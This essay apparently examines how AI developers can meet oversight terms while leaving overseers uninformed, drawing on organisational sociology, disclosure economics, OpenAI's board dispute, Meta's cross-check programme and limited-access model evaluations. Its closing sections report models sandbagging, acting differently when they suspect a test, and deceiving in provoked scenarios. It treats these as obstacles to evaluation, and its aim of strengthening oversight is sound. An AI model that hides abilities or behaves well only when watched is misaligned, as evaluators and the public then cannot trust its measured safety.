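# External oversight of AI developers, and how they can comply without informing the overseer

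## What outside overseers need to know, and how compliance can be empty

In external oversight of AI developers, outside evaluators, auditors, examiners, boards or advisers check the companies that build advanced AI systems. Oversight usually rests on written terms that set out what the overseer may see, whom it may question and what it may publish. A developer can meet all of these terms while the overseer stays ignorant of what they exist to reveal, which is called compliance in form. For example, an evaluator might ask for a new model's test results, the safety plan and the risk committee's minutes, and receive them all. But several managers knew the launch was risky and settled the matter at a meeting where nobody took notes. The evaluator didn't ask about the meeting because it had never heard of it, so its report describes each document correctly but omits the managers' decision, which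 mattered most.

The companies at issue are frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of these firms, defines a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Several outside organisations check these systems. METR, an American non-profit, measures how much work AI systems can do on their own and studies whether they could escape human control. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use and train them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff.

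According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment relies largely on public information and public products. When developers do share internal information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they have substantial influence over an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

### What there is to know

An overseer may want to know what a system does, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network or whether it disobeys instructions when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. Evaluators can learn much of this by testing the system, and they need little from the developer's staff beyond a working connection to it.

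No amount of model testing will show whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from the monitoring software, who inside the company can use the model before release, or whether the safety team finished its review or ran out of time. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole company, and they point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They therefore want auditors to see governance records and figures on how computing power is allocated, and to interview staff.

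The hardest thing for an overseer to learn is what the organisation is about to decide, such as when to launch, whether to waive a safeguard or whether to start a larger training run. Before the decision, the evidence is in drafts, chat threads and people's heads. Afterwards, it is too late for the overseer to object. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose a fresh review whenever a major change occurs, such as a new release or a serious incident. This is sensible, but someone has to tell the auditor that a change is coming, and for an unannounced launch, that has to be someone who works for the developer.

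Even a fully informed overseer needs specific claims to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control (the danger that AI systems escape human direction) are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but writes here in her own name, would rather have evaluators produce new evidence about the risk than certify existing claims. Vague claims also allow empty compliance, because an auditor can confirm that a company kept a promise of "appropriate safeguards" and still learn almost nothing.

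### Withholding within the terms

A developer can keep an overseer uninformed in at least eight ways without breaking a written term, whether because it wants to or merely because it finds informing the overseer a nuisance.

- Narrow scope: the contract covers the model that customers will use, while staff work with a more capable version that it does not mention.
- Curated evidence: employees choose which test runs go into the evaluator's folder, and they leave out the failures.
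- Delay: the logs arrive complete, two days after the launch.
- Excess volume: the evaluator requests the records of one incident and receives 400,000 chat messages with no index.
- Control over who may talk: the evaluator may interview anyone on a list of approved staff, and the engineer who opposed the launch is not on it.
- Redaction: lawyers black out a paragraph as a trade secret, and with it goes the company's own estimate of the risk.
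- Unrecorded channels: executives move an awkward discussion from the company's messaging system to the telephone.
- Silence on what nobody asked: the evaluator asks whether the model passed its last safety test, and the company truthfully answers yes without mentioning the four earlier failures.

Most of these terms also have innocent uses. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of safety and security are legitimately confidential, and suggest showing the most sensitive ones to a few auditors on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Cotra likewise treats redactions for intellectual property as a limit that evaluators have to work around. A small team may need a narrow scope to finish its work. An overseer therefore cannot infer bad faith from the terms alone.

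Some of these methods leave a record. The overseer can count redactions, refused interviews and late deliveries, complain about them in public and draw its own conclusions. It has no such record of what was said by telephone, or of a failed test run that was left out of the folder. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels by how far the auditor has to take the company's word, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. For now, then, auditors will be unable to detect some of what a developer hides.

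### Decoupling

Organisations can arrive at empty compliance without an executive scheming to bring it about. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, a founding paper in the sociology of organisations, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and written procedures) from its daily work. They argue that many organisations adopt formal structure because outsiders expect it, whereas the usual explanation was that it coordinates the work. A firm with the proper departments and policies looks responsible, attracts support and has a defence against charges of negligence, whether or not those departments improve its work.

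But general rules often fit particular work badly. An organisation could defy them and lose support, or obey them rigidly and cut off its dealings with the outside until the people who depend on it lose patience. It could also admit that the structure does not suit the work, or promise to reform it, but either would concede that the present structure is hollow. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations instead decouple the two, keeping the formal structure in good order for outsiders while letting the work follow practical needs. Inspection becomes a ceremony, because a serious inspection would expose the mismatch. Units coordinate informally, and people value colleagues who can get things done by breaking the rules.

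The meeting without notes fits this description. The risk committee keeps its minutes, while the people who have to ship the product talk in the corridor because that is where the work gets done. An overseer who studies the committee's papers is examining what the organisation presents to outsiders. Meyer and Rowan also observe that such organisations replace hard goals with categories they can always satisfy. Hospitals, in their example, treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. A developer makes the same substitution when it reports how many evaluations it completed but not what they would have missed.

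Outsiders help sustain this arrangement. In Meyer and Rowan's account, accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies accept credentials and vague goals at face value because a formal relationship is more stable than one based on inspection. Cotra worries about a similar problem with AI evaluators. If an evaluator investigates a company and reports only a general verdict, nobody else can tell whether the investigation was thorough or lazy, and the company can get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She proposes that evaluators publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can assess their work.

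Meyer and Rowan do not consider decoupling a kind of fraud. People inside a decoupled organisation mostly assume that their colleagues act in good faith, and this confidence may be what gets the best work out of them. Their paper illustrates its argument with examples but contains no measurements, though later fieldwork partly supports it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and around 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where no one coordinated the response across the firm, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged without being planned. A gap is therefore not proof of deliberate deception, and a firm with an honest chief executive can still have one.

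Decoupling can also occur when an organisation complies fully. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, which they consider more common and more consequential. In the second case, the organisation does what its policy requires, but it is unclear how that activity serves its purpose. They expect such organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals. AI safety testing is an obvious candidate. Companies run and report tests of whether their models behave as intended, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor who checks only that the company ran every required test will find full compliance. Oversight can fail in the same way when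 a company delivers every document on time but the overseer learns nothing from them.

### When silence gives something away

Economists studying sales in the early 1980s reached a more hopeful conclusion about hidden information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines whether a seller with poor goods could profit by keeping quiet about them. In its example, a seller offers boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can be vague or say nothing, but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards.

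If the label promises "at least six" apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Sellers can foresee this reasoning, so the seller with 100 apples labels the box, which gives the seller with 99 a reason to do the same, and so on down to the seller of an empty box, who alone has nothing to gain from a label. Economists call this unravelling.

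Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version for a seller who holds several pieces of data. Write x for the seller's data, r(x) for the report that the seller chooses to make, and θ for the quality of the product. The seller could always have shown x itself, so the chosen report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x], for every x.

A rational buyer who understands the seller's motives is right on average, so both sides, averaged over all possible data, equal E[θ], the expected quality before anyone speaks. If one quantity is never below another and their averages are equal, the two quantities must be equal, so the seller gains nothing by withholding data.

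This result depends on what the buyer knows and can do, so it does not carry over to AI developers. If it did, oversight would be easy, because the evaluator would treat every gap as an admission and developers would hurry to fill the gaps. Grossman's customers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom himself calls an extreme form of the assumption. An evaluator in a company of several thousand people has no way to verify that statement. The buyer can also respond to silence by paying less, whereas an evaluator with no say over a launch has no similar penalty to impose.

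Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the puzzle of managers who keep quiet even when disclosure would not damage the firm's earnings. The explanation that economists mostly took from his paper is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information to disclose. An invented case with numbers shows how much difference this makes. Say an overseer thinks it equally likely that a developer did or did not run a certain test, and that the test, if run, was equally likely to go well or badly. The developer publishes good results and sits on bad ones. The overseer hears nothing. Either there was no test (probability 1/2) or there was a test with a bad result (probability 1/4), so the chance that the silence conceals a bad result is

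1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

If the overseer had known that the test took place, the chance would have been 1. If it had thought the test only 20% likely, the chance would have been 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. The less an overseer knows about which tests, meetings and memos exist, the more easily a developer with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) shows that selective disclosure can persist even when investors have private information of their own. The manager in its model discloses only sufficiently favourable news.

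Withholding sometimes comes to light later. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes managers who stay silent until investors learn some bad news independently, then release information showing that matters are less bad than feared. The release shows that the managers had been withholding information. Similarly, a developer that responds to a leak within hours by producing a reassuring internal study has shown that it already had the study.

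People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which a sender held private information and could show it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. An audit differs greatly from a simple laboratory game, but it is probably the harder setting, because an overseer seldom finds out what it missed.

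### Two hundred documents

The effect of withholding on an inspection is easy to calculate. A developer holds 200 documents about a launch, 10 of them damaging. The overseer has time to read 20 and draws them at random. The first is harmless with probability 190/200, the second (if the first was harmless) with probability 189/199, and so on to the twentieth:

190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34.

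The overseer therefore finds at least one damaging document with probability 1 − 0.34, or about 66%. Now let the developer keep 5 of the 10 out of the pool. The pool holds 195 documents, 190 of them harmless, and the chance of drawing 20 harmless ones becomes

190/195 × 189/194 × … × 171/176 ≈ 0.58,

which leaves a 42% chance of a find. If the developer removes all 10, or picks the 20 documents itself, the chance is zero.

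A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an overseer initially thinks the developer is equally likely to have 10 damaging documents or none, then reads 20 harmless ones. How far the overseer's suspicion should fall depends on what the developer did to the pool of documents.

| What the developer does | Chance that the overseer finds a damaging document | Chance that 10 exist, given a clean sample |
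|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pool alone | 66% | 25% |
| Removes 5 of the 10 | 42% | 37% |
| Removes all 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Picks the 20 itself | 0% | 50% |

An overseer who wrongly believes that the pool is intact will lower its estimate to 25% in every row. In the last two rows the overseer has learned nothing, because the developer would have produced the same clean sample whether it had 10 damaging documents or none. Milgrom analysed a case much like the bottom row, in which a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact shown.

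Reading more documents protects the overseer only against an unlucky sample. If the pool is intact, reading 51 documents gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 that matter, but if those 10 have been removed, the overseer can read all 190 that remain and find nothing. A reliable count would help more. An overseer who knows from an independent register that there should be 200 documents, and who receives 190, is back in the position of Grossman's customer, who knows that the seller has counted the apples. The overseer can then ask for the missing ten by number.

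## Boards that were not told: OpenAI's nonprofit board and Meta's Oversight Board

A board can have strong legal powers and still know only what managers choose to tell it. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the company's chief executive. The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts, could overrule the company on individual cases. Former OpenAI directors say the chief executive withheld information from them or misinformed them, and the Oversight Board complained publicly that Facebook had given it incomplete answers.

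### What OpenAI's directors say they did not know

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In March 2024, the nonprofit's board still controlled what had become a large and fast-growing business, and still had to serve the original mission of building AI safely for humanity's benefit, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The directors had broad discretion to dismiss the chief executive. Few overseers of AI companies have had as much power. However, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a director, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, chaired the board, so the outside directors met with two of the managers they were supposed to oversee.

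Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes three of her examples. The directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. And on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

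The directors could not ask about the ChatGPT launch because they did not know about it. Altman may not have meant to hide it, since nobody could be sure beforehand that the product would set off a worldwide boom. But a board with a safety mission should not have to rely on managers' guesses about which products will matter. Altman's ownership of the fund is a narrower issue. It does not prove that he profited from the fund, but directors who counted him as independent needed to know about it.

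Inaccurate answers about safety are more serious than silence, because they make a director think the matter is closed, when silence might have led them to suspect a gap and ask again. If Toner is right, this was a breach rather than compliance in form, because no board's terms allow a chief executive to misinform it. She also said she could not share all her examples, which limits how far outsiders can check her account.

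### Testimony under oath

Toner later repeated part of this account in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024 for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. Thousands of pages of evidence became public before the trial in spring 2026, including partial depositions of Altman, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, according to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She attributed Altman's dismissal to a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor", not to any single act.

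Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Murati was not a director, so her testimony does not establish what the board knew. But she was a senior manager who described similar conduct, which makes the dispute harder to dismiss as a boardroom feud.

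According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal. But even if no one meant to deceive them, directors who first learn of a product from Twitter have not been kept informed.

KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with Altman, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned the mission Musk had funded, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman kept the board properly informed.

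### The dismissal and the WilmerHale review

The directors acted on their suspicions after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, came forward. He had been weighing concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever got in touch to express those concerns.

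On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. Its only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, Silicon UK reported. Four days later OpenAI decided to rehire both men. Toner and Sutskever left the board, and McCauley resigned after Altman's return, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors had used their strongest power, and as a result three of the four who dismissed Altman lost their seats.

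In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the full report (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns. The old board had not foreseen that dismissing him would destabilise the company. The lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and made him a director again. Its chair, Bret Taylor, accepted that the old board had acted in good faith.

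WilmerHale also found that the directors were not acting on worries about product safety or security, the pace of technology development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. Altman's defenders can cite this finding, but it concerns the directors' motives, and people who cannot find out how well the safety processes work may have no particular safety failure to object to. WilmerHale found that the board's statement of 17 November gave its reasons accurately, so the directors' complaint was a lack of candour. OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether that complaint was true.

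Critics fairly fault the old board for skipping a full inquiry, although one would have been difficult. To gather documents and interview staff on anything like WilmerHale's scale, the directors would have needed help from people who reported to Altman, and he would soon have heard about it. The new board could investigate openly, with management's cooperation. It also created an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline could have warned the old board earlier if its reports reached the directors without passing through management.

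### Meta's cross-check programme

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, gave its Oversight Board narrower authority. The company must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations. The Board sends the company questions when deciding a case. Facebook answered 130 of the 156 questions it received about decisions published by June 2021, answered 12 in part and declined 14, according to the Oversight Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*.

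The answer rate of 83% covers only the questions that the Board thought to ask, and the Board knew too little about a programme called cross-check to ask the right ones. Facebook started the programme in 2013 and kept lists of politicians, journalists, celebrities, large advertisers and others whose posts it particularly wanted to avoid removing by mistake. Facebook normally took down an ordinary user's post if it appeared to break the rules, but it sent a listed user's post to further reviewers and left it up in the meantime. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the lists, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

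Such a programme made sense because Facebook makes an enormous number of moderation decisions, and wrongly deleting a war reporter's post can do real harm. But delaying the removal of harmful posts also does harm. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that users viewed the video 56 million times before its removal. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It eventually told the Board that it had removed the content but had not disabled the account, which was the normal penalty.

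The Board first heard of cross-check in 2021, while it was reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Facebook itself had referred the case and asked for advice on how to treat political leaders, many of whom the Board now believes were on cross-check lists. Yet neither the referral nor the first case file mentioned the programme. Facebook described it only after the Board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation.

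In its May 2021 decision, the Oversight Board asked Facebook to explain how it selected accounts for cross-check and to publish error rates for cross-check and for ordinary moderation. Facebook said it was "implementing fully" the first recommendation, but the explanation it published gave no real criteria. It declined the second, saying its measurement systems were not designed for the "small number of decisions" made through cross-check.

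In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to the newspaper, cross-check had grown to include at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The company's published rules applied equally to everyone, but in practice it exempted favoured accounts, which some employees considered "not publicly defensible". This gap between rules and practice is decoupling of the kind that Meyer and Rowan described.

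Facebook's phrase and the newspaper's figure do not strictly contradict each other, because Facebook had counted decisions and the *Journal* counted users. Facebook told the Board that it completed fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day on average, and it later put its enforcement attempts at about 100 million a day. On those figures cross-check made up less than

10,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.01%

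of the total. The Board had never directly asked how large the programme was. Still, a reader of Facebook's reply would have pictured a short list of presidents and film stars, not one as long as the population of Denmark. Facebook admitted to the Board that it should not have used the phrase and that it could come across as misleading. In October 2021, by which time only a designated group of employees could add accounts, Meta counted about 660,000 listed users and entities, which is far fewer than 5.8 million but hardly small.

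### The Board's complaint and Meta's response

On 21 September 2021 the Oversight Board publicly called on Facebook to be open about cross-check, and it received a briefing the next day. A month later the Board said Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". It called the omission from the Trump referral unacceptable. It also objected that Facebook had described cross-check as additional review without explaining that some posts never got that review and stayed up. The *Journal* had cited a 2019 internal document according to which up to 90% of reports went unreviewed. Facebook disputed the rigour of such figures and told the Board that it was then reviewing 84% of the reported content from listed accounts.

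By then Facebook had asked the Board for a formal opinion on the programme. *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021) presented the request as proactive, though it came about two weeks after the *Journal*'s first article. Facebook also agreed to give the Board the documents behind the newspaper's reporting and to supply wider context in future cases. The promise of wider context was potentially more useful, since the Board would not have to guess what to ask.

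The inquiry took more than a year. The Board put 74 questions to Meta, which answered 58 fully, 11 in part and five not at all, and sometimes took months to respond. The Board repeatedly asked to see the list of protected accounts. Meta refused, citing users' privacy, although the Board had legal advice that Meta could have addressed this concern and disclosed more. Almost five months after the first request, Meta supplied a list without names that gave each account's type, its country and language where the user had selected them, and whether Meta classed it as "civic" or as a business partner. For a quarter of the Instagram accounts, the Board learned only that they existed. It therefore could not check whether Meta protected journalists and dissidents in a given country as well as it protected the officials they criticised.

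The Board's persistent questioning did bring out new facts. In 2021 Facebook had denied "whitelisting", which it defined as exempting accounts from enforcement of its rules. In 2022 Meta disclosed that, outside cross-check, it had a system of "technical corrections", automatic exceptions that blocked particular penalties for particular accounts about a thousand times a day. Meta dates this system to early 2022, but it admitted to the Board that earlier exceptions had accumulated until some accounts escaped many kinds of enforcement. The Board also established that, as of mid-2022, about a third of the content in cross-check could not reach it on appeal, so it could not have ruled on those posts even if Meta had been completely candid.

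In its December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board concluded that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than the human rights commitments Meta had cited in its defence. The United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 42% of the content reviewed because its author was on a list. The Board traced the opinion to Meta's failure to disclose key information during the Trump case.

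Meta responded to the 32 recommendations in March 2023. It said it would implement 11 fully and 15 in part, study one further and take no action on five. It agreed to brief the Board on the programme twice a year, clear the backlog of delayed reviews and publish the number of accounts with technical corrections. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets for bad actors. For similar reasons, it would not tell users when a post they had reported was getting special treatment.

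### Dismissing and publishing

Both boards relied on insiders who came forward. OpenAI's outside directors heard from Sutskever, who sat on the board with them. The Oversight Board learned the scale of cross-check from a newspaper's reporting on Haugen's documents, four months after it decided the Trump case. It had found out earlier that the programme was relevant, but only because it asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through the ordinary process. Other overseers could ask the same question without knowing the name of whatever the company has left out.

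The Oversight Board could not dismiss anyone at Facebook, but it could publish its findings. It counted the questions Facebook had not answered, quoted the misleading phrase and described what Facebook had omitted, so Facebook had to answer a specific public charge. When OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, they told the public little more than that he had lacked candour. They may have been cautious because directors normally owe their company confidentiality, but this left employees and investors with no evidence for judging the decision. Toner did not explain herself at length until six months later, when she was no longer on the board.

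Publishing works much better when the overseer has independent evidence. In May 2021, before the leak, the Board complained in a published decision that there was little public information about cross-check. In response, Facebook published a vague explanation and referred to a "small number of decisions". It agreed to share internal documents only after the *Journal* reported on them.

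## Pre-release testing with limited access, 2023 to 2026

Evaluators who test an AI model before its release can observe its behaviour directly, so they rely less than a board does on what managers tell them. But the developer chooses which version they test, how long they have and how much they learn about the model's training. The developer can therefore truthfully say that outsiders tested its model, even if those outsiders had little chance of finding a problem.

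### What companies allowed in 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic let METR, then called ARC Evals, test GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch reviewed the companies' public statements and concluded that METR seemed to have had no special access since those tests, though many people in AI safety assumed it had. The blog found only one recent case of a company letting an outside evaluator test for dangerous abilities before release, when Google DeepMind shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK AI Security Institute.

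These groups received only versions with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They could not fine-tune the models, meaning train them further on their own examples. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, DeepMind also left its safety filters on. For the other model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepMind shared only high-level test results.

The leading American companies had also signed voluntary White House commitments that included external red-teaming, in which outside specialists try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model. AI Lab Watch pointed out that this usually means a handful of experts trying out a model for about ten hours each, whereas evaluators run standardised tests that took them about 10,000 hours to develop. A company could therefore keep its red-teaming commitment without giving any evaluator access to its models.

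The blog could have missed private arrangements, and access has improved since. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eight evaluations that METR ran in partnership with developers between September 2024 and November 2025. Apollo Research said in May 2026 that it had been working with all the frontier companies on their pre-release evaluations. The debate is now mostly about the terms of access.

### Days instead of months

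In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its own staff and outside groups only days to assess new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one tester called the change "reckless".

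The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's own documents show that it gave outside evaluators similarly little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. These evaluators had roughly a quarter of that.

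### How each limit weakens a conclusion

An evaluator with "black-box" access can send prompts to a model and read its answers, but cannot examine its inner workings. If the model never gives a dangerous answer, it may be incapable of one, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt. The number of runs matters too. Suppose a model behaves well in 500 test runs. If it misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance of 500 clean runs is

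(1 − p)^500,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.006. With 95% confidence, then, the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 0.6%, and a rate just below that would still produce nearly 6,000 incidents in a million uses. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could get more precise estimates from fewer runs if they could see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each piece of text.

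Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Without seeing it, an evaluator can't easily tell a model that failed a task from one that held back, which researchers call sandbagging, and can't see whether the model suspected a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers deleted reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who sees only good behaviour may therefore be measuring how the model acts when it thinks it is being tested. To run this experiment, evaluators need to be able to edit the reasoning as well as read it.

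Evaluators with one to three weeks mostly have to use tests they already have. According to Charnock and colleagues, they usually can't design new tests, build special software for the model or repeat failed runs. Giving evaluators more documents won't help much, because they don't have time to read them.

METR tested Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected partners in June 2026, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, says only that METR's testing was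 "consistent with" the company's own conclusion. That is accurate, but Anthropic printed METR's full caveats nearly fifty pages later.

Finally, the evaluator may have the wrong version of the model. Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and someone who steals the model or gets round its safeguards may recover that ability. In Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5, published in OpenAI's system card for the model, the standard reasoning version acted deceptively in about 4% of runs and a "helpful-only" version in 28%. The tests deliberately provoked deception, so neither figure predicts everyday behaviour. Still, an evaluator with access only to the standard version would have reported its rate correctly but missed the higher one.

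### Llama 4 and Claude Fable 5

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed that even a public test can measure a different model from the one people receive. Meta advertised Maverick's second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The ranked model was a variant that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the public could not download it. Meta's announcement called this variant an "experimental chat version", but many readers thought the ranking described the model they could download. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have been clearer. The downloadable version later ranked outside the top 30.

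LMArena measures what users like, so nobody was relying on it to detect a dangerous model. But a developer could do the same in a safety evaluation by submitting a well-behaved variant and releasing another under the same name. To rule this out, an evaluator would need a way to confirm that the tested and released models are identical.

Users of Claude Fable 5 could not always tell what happened to their requests. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. If a request concerned hacking or dangerous biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled it instead and the user saw a notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage from the 319-page system card about a different safeguard, for requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train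 large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the model internally, and users would not be able to see this. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, the launch announcement did not mention this safeguard.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but an evaluator testing whether a model could speed up AI research would ask for exactly the kind of work it covered. If Fable 5 wrote a poor training program, the evaluator could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had weakened the answer, and repeating the test would not help. METR had tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5, so the problem would mainly have affected independent evaluators using the public version.

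*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers, including AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected to the limits within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that Anthropic would reduce his access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

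Anthropic apologised the day after the release, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. The company said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner. Anthropic then changed the safeguard so that it visibly passed these requests to Opus 4.8, or gave software developers a reason for the refusal, and it revised the system card on 11 June.

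This engineering explanation is reasonable, but the original design was still bad for anybody trying to measure the model. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the safeguard, which is how critics found it so quickly. Without the paragraph disclosing it, an evaluator would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Visible restrictions also interfere with evaluations, but evaluators can account for them. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical assignments, and that Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The evaluators reported separate results for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its private questions.

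### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5

In August 2025 METR tried to make up for limited access by asking the developer direct questions. It had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 and could read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. METR used an automated monitor to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. Human reviewers who read the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes considered whether it was being tested, and once identified the exact METR task.

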